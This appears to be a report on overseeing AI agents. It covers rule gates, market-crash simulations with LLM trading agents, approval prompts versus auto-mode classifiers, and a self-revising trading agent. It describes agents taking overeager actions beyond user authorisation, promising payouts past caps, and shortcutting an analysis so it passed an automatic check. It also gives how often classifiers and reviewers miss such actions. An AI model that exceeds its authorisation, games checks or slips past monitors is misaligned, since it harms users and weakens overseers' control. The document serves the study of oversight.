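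Rules can also be missing from the checks. Hong and colleagues coded checks by hand for only 23 of the 88 rules in a policy for a medical-records agent. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes an automatic translation of the same policy that covered more of the rules. Standard software then flagged rules that conflict or can never have any effect. Such software cannot analyze every set of rules. Ray proves that if a set's counters only go up and each is compared with a fixed number, as in a spending cap, a program can always determine whether the rules could ever refuse anything. If the rules may use two counters that also go down, no program can determine this in every case.

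Even a gate that enforces its rules perfectly, as LeanGuard's does, can miss policy violations. A model that read the full company policy flagged 6.5% of the guarded runs with feedback, compared with 9.7% of the unguarded ones. Sankar and colleagues found that some of these flags were the judging model's mistakes, but other flagged runs broke requirements that the Lean rules did not cover or relied on confirmations that the customer had never given. A gate on tool calls also cannot stop harm done by words. For example, an agent that cannot pay more than $500 can still promise a customer $5,000. In customer-service and travel tasks where the harm lay in the agent's reply, attacks succeeded in 30.2% of guarded runs and 41.0% of unguarded ones.

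### When a block does harm

Stopping an agent is not always safe. If an agent changing a customer's flight cancels the old booking first and a spending cap then blocks the new one, the customer has no flight. If thieves place 50 orders with a stolen card, a limit of ten cancellations an hour prevents the agent from cancelling most of them in the first hour. In trading, a rule that blocks all new orders after a large loss also blocks the sale that would prevent a larger one. Limits should therefore distinguish actions that add risk from actions that reduce it. A shop, for example, could cap refunds tightly but let its agent freely cancel payments that have not yet gone out.

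Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without a gate that used a small model as its judge. In 34 tasks an attack succeeded only without the gate, and in five it succeeded only with it. In a larger test of 949 runs per version, the gate cut successful attacks from 45 to four. However, it blocked 78% of calls, and the agent finished 18.0% of its tasks instead of 25.4%. Because the agent reacts to refusals, researchers cannot tell from logs of an unguarded agent how it would behave with a gate. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for guardrails on a coding agent. Reviewers compared 300 guarded runs with unguarded ones and found that the guardrails made 129 safer. The agent lost useful work in 55 runs, and in seven the guardrails introduced abnormal behaviour.

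Agents often recover badly when an action is blocked. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports the test of a safeguard for customer transactions that Dantas and colleagues describe. After a block, the better of the two small models tested succeeded in 21% of simpler tasks, and success was close to zero in complex retail tasks. The safeguard was itself a model, and it let the agent's last proposal through after three attempts, so it was not a hard limit.

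Checking the whole plan in advance can prevent an agent from getting stuck halfway. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent first writes its plan as a kind of flowchart. A program then tries to prove that every path through the plan follows the rules and that none leads to a dead end. In one example, a plan for cancelling a flight checks that the customer booked within the past 24 hours but doesn't check whether they have already flown. The program rejects the plan before the agent touches the booking. A gate still checks each call as it happens, and after a refusal the agent can consult the plan for another way forward.

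On 207 tasks with four models, no run using the method broke the formal rules, while the alternatives that He and colleagues tested complied in at most 93% of runs. The method's success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. It suits standard procedures, such as cancellations and returns, because people have to check the formal rules by hand for each field. When the program cannot fully verify a plan, the agent follows the best partly verified version and relies on the gate for the rest.

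A halt raises the same difficulty because it can come between two steps that belong together. If the shop's halt triggers after the agent has marked a jacket as returned but before it has refunded the customer, the records are wrong and the customer is still owed money. The shop can avoid this by combining the two steps into a single operation that either finishes or changes nothing, and by having the halt block new operations but let any already under way finish.

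## What happens to limits when many agents act at once?

The limits described so far apply to one agent at a time. If a shop ran 50 refund agents and gave each a $2,000 daily cap, it could pay out $100,000 in a day without any agent breaking a rule. The shop could prevent this by putting all 50 under one cap. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends monitoring a rolling ceiling across agents that share a model, because one update by the model's vendor could change the behaviour of all of them at once.

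A shared cap is harder to arrange in a financial market, where the agents belong to different owners and affect one another through the price. Wang and Saxena simulated such a market to find out how many agents it takes to cause a crash and which limits prevent one. They first measured how real models trade, then built simulated traders that behave the same way.

### How three models reacted to a headline

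Wang and Saxena showed 108 market snapshots to each of three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In each snapshot, the model held 300 shares in a large US company and had to decide whether to buy, sell or hold. Each model made this decision three times per snapshot. The snapshots differed in how the price had moved over the last five minutes, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise, and in whether the position was new or already 3% below its purchase price. Half of the snapshots included an unsourced headline saying that the SEC, the US securities regulator, was investigating the company's accounts.

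With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77% of cases. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Without the headline, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just dropped 6% and its position was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

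Wang and Saxena imitated multi-role trading systems by giving Luna and DeepSeek a prompt in which analysts summarised the market and a risk manager urged the trader to protect its capital. They also tested headlines about a lowered profit forecast and a chief executive's resignation. For every combination of headline and prompt, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. The prompt only described a team to a single model, so a system with a separate agent to check the news might do better.

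The models also traded on hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold everything in response to a fake press release from 2000 that had cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on two other hoaxes, a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Its responses usually said that the news needed confirmation. The other two models sold at least 90% of the time after the same two hoaxes.

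Gemini's response to the tweet suggests that recognising an old hoax does little to protect against a new one. When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and it usually identified the hoax when it didn't sell. After Wang and Saxena replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases.

### A few hundred agents and a crash

The simulation covers one hour of trading in a single stock. The stock's true value stays at $100, so any lower price is a measurable error. Value traders, who represent ordinary investors looking for bargains, buy 80 shares per second for each dollar the price is below $100. Each agent manages 300 shares for one owner and makes a decision every 240 seconds, about as long as TradingAgents, a popular academic design, takes to make one. The agents start at different points in this cycle, and they buy and sell as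 often as the model they copy did in similar conditions.

Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks arrives:

- **Fake headline:** the report of an SEC investigation reaches each agent with a probability of 14 in 15.
- **Smaller sale:** an outside seller unloads 120,000 shares over ten minutes.
- **Larger sale:** an outside seller unloads 220,000 shares over five minutes, which imitates the US flash crash of 2010, when prices fell about 9% and recovered within the hour.

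Without agents, we can estimate the effect of the two sales with a simple calculation. The price settles where the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells, so the gap in dollars is the number of shares sold per second divided by 80. The smaller sale, at 200 shares a second, produces a gap of $2.50, and the larger one, at 733 a second, produces a gap of $9.17. In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6% and 9.2%.

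The headline alone lowered the price by only 0.1%. Wang and Saxena define a crash as a fall of at least 5%. With 100 DeepSeek agents in the market, the headline caused a crash in 2% of runs, rising to 30% with 150 agents and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever model the agents copied.

Those 300 agents together own 90,000 shares, fewer than the outside seller sells in the smaller sale. But they sell within four minutes instead of ten, and each sells its 300 shares in a single order. If their orders arrived at an even rate, the gap would be about $4.40, just short of a crash. But they arrive unevenly, and in this market each share sold moves the price further when the price is already volatile. When Wang and Saxena removed this effect of volatility, or had each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused any crashes.

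The agents' owners bore much of the cost. With 400 agents, they lost 5.2% of their holdings because most of the shares sold for at least 5% less than they were worth. An attacker who had bet on the price falling before posting the headline would have profited without breaking into any of the agents.

If a model sells when prices fall, a crash can happen without an attacker. The market on its own easily absorbed the smaller sale, but adding 300 DeepSeek agents led to a crash in 94% of runs. With 400 of them, the fall after the larger sale deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. Luna agents didn't worsen the fall after either sale, because Luna doesn't react to prices alone. These results are less certain than those for the headline, because the simulation uses only nine model answers for each market state. Resampling those answers gave a range of 15.8% to 18.1% for the deeper fall, and of 40% to 100%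 for the share of runs that crashed after the smaller sale.

### Which limits prevented the crash

Wang and Saxena then tested three controls, separately and together:

- **Halt:** new orders freeze for ten minutes when the price falls within one minute by more than three times its usual variation.
- **Loss limit:** an agent has to stop trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position, and it can never hold more than 300 shares. The software uses the broker's prices, not anything that the model has read.
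- **Source check:** an agent can act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

The table shows how far the price fell, on average, at its lowest point with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Controls | Fake headline | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
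| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The halt worked against every shock because it responds to the price, whatever the agents' reason for selling. The loss limit was less effective against the headline because agents sold before they had lost anything, and 6% of those runs still crashed. The cap of 300 shares could not have prevented these crashes, because all 400 agents could sell everything at once without exceeding it.

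The source check stopped only the false headline, because in the other two shocks the agents were reacting to real prices. The check also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, as it might if a second outlet copied the first, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs. Adding the halt and the loss limit prevented all of those crashes. A check of the source's name would probably have missed the real hoaxes, which came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service.

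### Stopping an agent or selling its shares

A loss limit can also work by selling the agent's position. Investors often use this kind of limit, called a stop-loss order, to keep a small loss from becoming a large one. In the simulation, stop-loss orders with the same 3% threshold caused the price to fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks.

The first forced sales lower the price, which pushes more agents past 3%, and their sales lower it again. Software triggers these sales directly from the broker's prices, so they can happen between the agents' four-minute cycles. Each share sold lowers the price by at least $0.0004, so if 400 agents sold their 120,000 shares almost at once, they would take $48 off a $100 stock even before volatility increased the effect of each sale. Adding the halt didn't help, because stop-loss orders bypassed it. The 50 exceptions may be the runs in which Luna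 agents faced the smaller sale, because the 2.6% price drop there would not have reached the threshold.

This complicates the principle that a limit should leave an agent free to reduce its own risk. One investor in a large market reduces risk by selling after a loss, but when hundreds of agents hold the same stock and follow the same rule, each sale adds to the others' losses. A designer who tests one agent at a time could therefore prefer the stop-loss order without seeing the damage it does when many agents use it.

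An agent that has to stop trading might be left holding a stock that is falling for good reason. Wang and Saxena tested this with true news that cut the stock's real value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the halt and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. The test involved a single drop, after which holding was the right choice. If a company's value kept falling, a person would need some way to sell the shares held by an agent that had stopped trading.

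### The exchange's pause and the cost of false halts

US exchanges pause trading in large stocks after a sharp price move, under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. In Wang and Saxena's version, the price cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

The fake headline never triggered this pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, even though the price fell by 8.2% with 400 DeepSeek agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price, and the boundary fell with the average. The larger outside sale triggered two pauses per run, but the agents still deepened that fall from 9.2% to 12.9%.

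The agents' own halt reacts sooner because a much smaller fall within a single minute triggers it. It therefore also stops trading when nothing is wrong. In a calm market, one sale of 300 shares lowers the price by about 12 cents. The random variation built into the simulation puts the trigger below 25 cents, so two or three such sales close together may halt trading.

In an hour without any shock, 400 DeepSeek agents set off 0.6 halts on average, and 400 Gemini agents, which trade more, set off 2.4. At ten minutes each, those halts would stop the Gemini agents for about 24 minutes of the hour. With the loss limit on as well, the Gemini agents traded 4.1% of their holdings per hour instead of 9.8%, partly because the 300-share cap prevents an agent from adding to its initial position. Raising the trigger from three to five times the usual variation cut the halts to 0.2 for DeepSeek and 1.5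 for Gemini. Combined with the loss limit, the looser halt still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of its size without agents. This combination seems a good choice for an owner who invests for months and loses little from a ten-minute delay.

### What the result depends on

The simulated stock is thinly traded, so selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers its price by 2.6%. The number of agents needed for a crash rises roughly in proportion to the market's depth. With five times the depth, 1,500 agents crashed the market in every run. That is about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the US broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and follow the same model's decisions.

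When each agent acted on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in 13% of runs instead of all of them, though 600 agents still did so in 97%. Faster agents did more harm because they sold again before the value traders had absorbed the previous sales. When 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions every 60 seconds, the larger fall deepened to 35.9%.

Making the agents less alike had mixed effects. A mix of the three models crashed the market after the headline as often as DeepSeek agents alone did, but it deepened the larger outside fall less, to 12.8%. Giving DeepSeek agents five investor personalities, such as a cautious retiree and a day trader, cut crashes with 200 agents to 4% of runs, but 400 agents still crashed the market every time. The personalities also made Luna agents dangerous when prices fell, because one of the five was a trend-following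 trader. In all 15 variations of the market and the agents, the halt and the loss limit together kept each fall within 1.1 percentage points of its size without agents.

The simulated agents have no memory or analysts of their own and no owner watching. To check them, Wang and Saxena had Luna itself make each agent's decisions for the ten minutes after the headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as with the simulated agents.

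The assumption that value traders know what the stock is worth and never run out of money favours stopping over selling, because it lets the price recover once the agents stop selling. In a real panic, those traders might leave the market too.

### Limits for a whole population

Other simulations also suggest that using models from different companies does little to prevent agents from all selling together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models' trading decisions after removing the part that corrected a wrong price. More capable models made more similar decisions, while sharing a developer did not predict similarity. As with panels of reviewers, adding agents cannot cancel out what their decisions have in common. For these models, the average decision of even a huge population would still have about half the variance of a single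 model's decisions.

Similar behaviour isn't always harmful. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, replacing random traders with models brought the price closer to the true value when the models had accurate information. When all the models read the same misleading commentary, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI advisers that manage many clients' savings and found that automatic risk rules, not shared opinions, drove market-wide selling. The rules cut a client's shareholdings when prices became volatile or losses passed a threshold. Spreading clients across more model providers changed the measure of extreme selling by only 0.2%. Varying the rules' settings, spreading trades over time and adding a circuit breaker on participation together reduced that measure by 63%. Kohli compares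 the problem to the crash of October 1987, when institutions managed $60–90 billion under formulas that sold as prices fell.

This result and the stop-loss experiment both suggest that designers should test a safety rule on the whole population of agents that will follow it. Owners can install a price-based halt without knowing what other agents are doing, since everyone can see the price. But if only one owner installs it, it only keeps that owner's agent out of the selling. To prevent the crash, most of the agents need a halt, and a broker or regulator is better placed to require that. The Bank of England is considering "kill switches" of this kind, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall of the Bank's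 Financial Policy Committee warned in November that trading agents could amplify volatility.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for populations of agents in general. Software would watch for warning signs such as a sudden jump in transactions between agents. It would first slow the most active agents, and pause all non-essential activity only if the problem were severe. The stop-loss result suggests that such a breaker should hold agents where they are rather than make them all withdraw, because a mass withdrawal could cause the cascade the breaker is meant to prevent.

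## Should a person or a model approve risky actions?

Hard limits cannot settle every decision. A gate can block a refund above $500, but no fixed rule can determine whether a user who asked an agent to tidy up old files wanted a particular folder deleted. Many agents handle such decisions with an approval prompt. The harness pauses, shows the user the tool call it is about to run, and waits for them to allow or refuse it. A second model can make the same decision without waiting for the user.

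The published evidence favours having a model approve long streams of routine commands, because people soon stop reading the approval prompts. People are more useful when they have few decisions to make and enough time and information to judge them, for example when they approve a plan.

### Why people stop reading prompts

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. A long session can bring hundreds of prompts, and because nearly all of them are for harmless actions, reading each one carefully comes to seem a waste of time. This leads to approval fatigue, in which people keep clicking "allow" but no longer check what they are allowing.

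People were approving requests with little scrutiny before language-model agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 and 2012 showing that people accept consent notices that resemble familiar boilerplate, and that few pay attention to the permissions an app requests at installation.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic gave in March 2026. Most commands deserve approval, so this rate proves little by itself. The steps users take to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

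*Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A tool that learns from its user's approvals could therefore start allowing actions the user never considered.

Prompts can also be useless to people who read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had not made clear what the command would do. For instance, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

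### The test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that compared people with the classifier model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran, and auto mode judged the same commands.

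| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports that testers refused 143 commands and the classifier blocked 937, and it gives the counts for both kinds of disagreement between them. The other figures here are calculated from those. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so their errors overlapped with the classifier's, as two models' errors often do.

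Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, which could account for some of the drop.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the commands were obviously dangerous from their text, which suits a classifier that works from that text. The danger in the PocketOS deletion was harder to spot because the request identified the live volume only by a number. The testers had none of their own data at risk, and someone guarding a real company's database might read more carefully. Anthropic gives no false-block figures for either side of this experiment, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

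People did much better in an independent study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 US residents from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who were asked to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of those seven and about 6% of the actions the task required.

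Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's sessions averaged about 11 minutes, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third should have been refused, so participants had reason to stay alert. Not all of their approvals were lapses. In this group, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people might welcome, but only 21% allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

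Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, quotes an engineer who goes back to checking each call by hand when a session touches production systems. If many users do this, the manual sessions include more of the work in which serious harm is possible, and the comparison makes manual approval look worse than it is.

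### How the classifier decides

New Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any user rule that would let arbitrary code run without review.

Anthropic withholds tool results from the classifier, as well as the agent's explanations. This keeps planted instructions away from the classifier, but if the agent wants to cancel job 123 and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the number came from a real query or the agent made it up. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the classifier became worse at judging overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. By August 2026, Anthropic had given the classifier a few selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public and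 whether a command would discard unsaved work.

The classifier's quick filter is instructed to block when in doubt, and the same model then reasons about whatever the filter flags. If the action is still blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and returns the decisions to the user. If it is running without a user, the process ends.

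The classifier's 17% miss rate on overeager actions is based on nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, a request that did not necessarily cover overwriting the project's history.

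Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently stress-tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They found that it let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation, including 70.3% of those the classifier reviewed. They caution against comparing this with Anthropic's 17%, because their test puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which ordinary work rarely does. Auto mode's miss rate was 11% for plainly dangerous commands, 17% for overeager ones and 81% for ambiguous ones. Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, but the order makes sense, because an action is harder to judge from the command alone when the decision depends more on what the user meant.

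Results on prompt injection are harder to credit to the classifier. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with all permission checks off, so the classifier had almost no attacks to stop. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant permission prompts, but wants more independent confirmation before he believes it has solved prompt injection. He doubts that any reviewer of this type could catch a malicious software package that the agent runs because it is following a project's own instructions.

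### Showing the effects of a command

People and classifiers can't always tell whether a command is safe just by reading it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that deletes old build files and recompiles a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command might remove files that the computer can regenerate in one folder, but the source code and its entire history in another.

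Their system, Caper, runs the command before anybody approves it:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's sandbox, then runs the command there with the network off and holds back the output.
2. It reduces the record of what happened to a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any passwords or keys that the command read.
3. A model compares the report with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent gets the output. If it refuses, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

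Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a protected file, and on 102 copies of those tasks with a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks under Caper and in at least 35.3% under each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked one of the harmless copies. One of the six systems was Anthropic's auto mode, but the test used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so that result does not measure the product Anthropic ships.

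Caper turns the network off during a trial run because it cannot reverse anything that has already left the machine. With the PocketOS deletion, it could have reported an attempt to contact Railway, but not what Railway would have done in response. Wu and colleagues used only a model as the approver, so they did not test whether the same report helps people. It probably would, since a list of files about to be deleted is easier to judge than a line of code. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts also show whether an action can be undone.

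### Where people do better

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that people engage with plans, although they often reject one because they want the work done differently, not because they have spotted a danger. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. But the agent may not keep to the plan after it is approved.

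*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans as one of several alternatives to approving actions one at a time. Another is to let people change a proposal. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can either ask a person to confirm an action or hand control to the person, who corrects the details before the action runs.

People also know things that nobody has written down. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on everyday research tasks. The report distinguishes three ways for a person to oversee an agent: auditing its work afterwards, watching it live, and steering it beforehand.

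In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed the automatic check. The team found the shortcut only by auditing the steps the agent had taken. They considered the result unacceptable because the laboratory's method is meant to preserve the differences between flies.

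Such audits take time. Passi and Singh cite an earlier study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Anyone checking the answer would have had to read those messages.

In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The lead researcher checked this kind of work live with a graph of the left and right legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. Checking the graph takes far less effort than following a scrolling log, but it can miss errors. For example, if the agent confuses two programming languages that number video frames differently, every label shifts by one frame and the graph still looks right.

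The laboratory's team examined finished runs rather than following the agents continuously, so this example shows what a useful live display might contain, but not that people can keep up with an agent at full speed.

The team also debated how much to tell the agent in advance. With a short prompt, the agent had to work out the method itself, and it did slightly worse in a small trial. A detailed prompt cost more to run, and one researcher worried that it gave away the solution the team wanted to test. Ordinary users face a related problem, because they gain little from delegating work if they have to spell out every step.

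Steering also includes setting permissions, and Yan's experiment suggests that people find it hard to commit to rules in advance. A third group of participants chose a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until the action came up. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only 40% of excessive actions, a smaller share than the people who had set no rules. Yan later recruited extra participants for this group alone, so assignment to the groups was not fully random.

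The fieldwork comes from one laboratory and gives no error rates, so it cannot establish whether people or models catch more mistakes, but it helps explain why approval prompts work badly. Passi and Singh say that people can oversee an agent only if they know its abilities and limits, can see what it is doing, control it, and step in before a failure does serious damage. An approval prompt lets people step in but may give them little of the information they need to decide when to do so.

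Experience with agents may not give people the knowledge they need to oversee them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of automation weakens the critical judgement that overseers need. Passi and Singh add that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because users become complacent.

Companies that use auto mode still keep people in charge of some decisions. Vorwerck's article describes engineers at the self-driving technology company Nuro and the healthcare technology company Garner Health who want to check anything the agent sends to a colleague. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, but the practice matches its own advice that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

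### How many actions can one person review?

If a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, the reviewing takes

2,000 × 30 s = 60,000 s ≈ 16.7 hours.

That is more than two full-time jobs with no breaks. One reviewer working an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds per action. Yan's participants who approved everything took about eight seconds per action, which would cut the total to 4.4 hours, but they let through 40% of the actions they should have stopped.

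A classifier can reduce the reviewer's load by passing on only the actions it flags. Suppose that two of the 2,000 actions are harmful and that auto mode's published error rates apply. The quick filter alone wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together wrongly block 0.4%. The quick filter would flag about 172 actions, roughly one in 90 of them harmful, and reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take 86 minutes. The full two-stage system would flag about ten, of which one or two would be harmful. The reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in under two hours. A reviewer who finds something wrong in every sixth case also has more reason to keep reading than one who finds it in every thousandth. However, the reviewer never sees the harmful actions that the classifier misses.

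Flagging more actions for human review is not always safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and compares a gate that refers five actions a day with one that refers 500. Suppose the five include 80% of the harmful actions and the reviewer, still fresh, stops 60% of those. Together, the gate and reviewer stop 48% of all harmful actions. If the 500 include every harmful action but the reviewer, now tired, stops only 15% of them, the overall rate falls to 15%. These percentages are illustrative, and the paper's own results come from modelling, not tests on people.

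Referring an action to a person can even undo a correct decision. In another of Yan's groups, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the request. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. If the model had refused all ten, it would have stopped all seven, but it would also have blocked three of the 11 actions that the user needed. When an action is easy to repeat later, returning a refusal to the agent is therefore often better than showing the person another prompt. A person's time is better spent on the few actions where a wrong approval and a wrong refusal would both do serious harm.

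### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. The duty covers only agents that are used for purposes the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, or that serve as safety components in certain regulated products.

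The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems. An amendment agreed in 2026 moved it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. People who press an "allow" button without reading would have formal power to stop the system, but the button would do little to help them understand it or resist automation bias.

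## What have live deployments shown?

A benchmark tests an oversight mechanism on cases chosen in advance. A live deployment also shows whether the mechanism was on and working when it was needed. In 2026, detailed records came from a personal trading agent, two fleets of trading agents configured by their users, and a series of accidents at AI laboratories, and in each of them people relied on a limit that was not in force.

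### A trading agent that revises its own rules

*AllPath* describes an agent that Tian Zhang, who wrote the study with Meng Li, has run since August 2026. The agent trades US shares and options at live market prices in a paper account, with pretend money. Each of its strategies is a text file with a reason for the investment, rules for buying and selling, an authorisation level that sets which actions need approval, and a status such as "draft" or "active". During trading hours, ordinary code checks the rules against current prices every 15 to 60 minutes. Each night, a Claude model reviews the day and can propose changes to the strategies.

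Three layers check what the agent does:

- **Code** caps the value of each order and the number of trades per day. It also accepts a revision only if the strategy file has not changed by a single byte since the model drafted the proposal, the version number goes up, and nothing changes except the reasoning and the rules. The agent can therefore tighten a stop-loss but cannot give itself permission to trade without approval.
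- **Self-review** is limited to 12 rounds of tool use a night. The reviewing model can read data, write notes and propose revisions, but it has no tool for placing orders or approving anything.
- **Zhang** approves or rejects proposals on a screen that recalculates each change against the current file.

For the first two and a half weeks, every revision from the nightly review needed Zhang's approval. For the next five weeks, those revisions took effect automatically once they passed the code's checks. Revisions from Zhang's chats with the agent still needed approval.

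| | Nightly review, with approval | Nightly review, automatic | Chat, with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 11–27 August | 27 August–2 October | 27 August–2 October |
| Proposals | 6 | 56 | 57 |
| Applied | 4 | 56 | 53 |
| Rejected by Zhang | 2 | – | 1 |
| Replaced by a newer draft | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Rejected by code | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rejected nightly proposals followed a rise in share prices that had left the agent's planned purchase prices too far below the market. The agent proposed buying closer to the market price. Zhang thought semiconductor shares move in cycles and preferred to wait for prices to come back down. Code could not have settled this disagreement, because both proposals were well formed and within the caps. Zhang wrote this explanation for the rejections two to three weeks later, so it is weaker evidence than the decision log.

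The six approval decisions took a median of 8.8 hours, and one took more than three days because of a weekend. Automatic revisions took effect within about two minutes.

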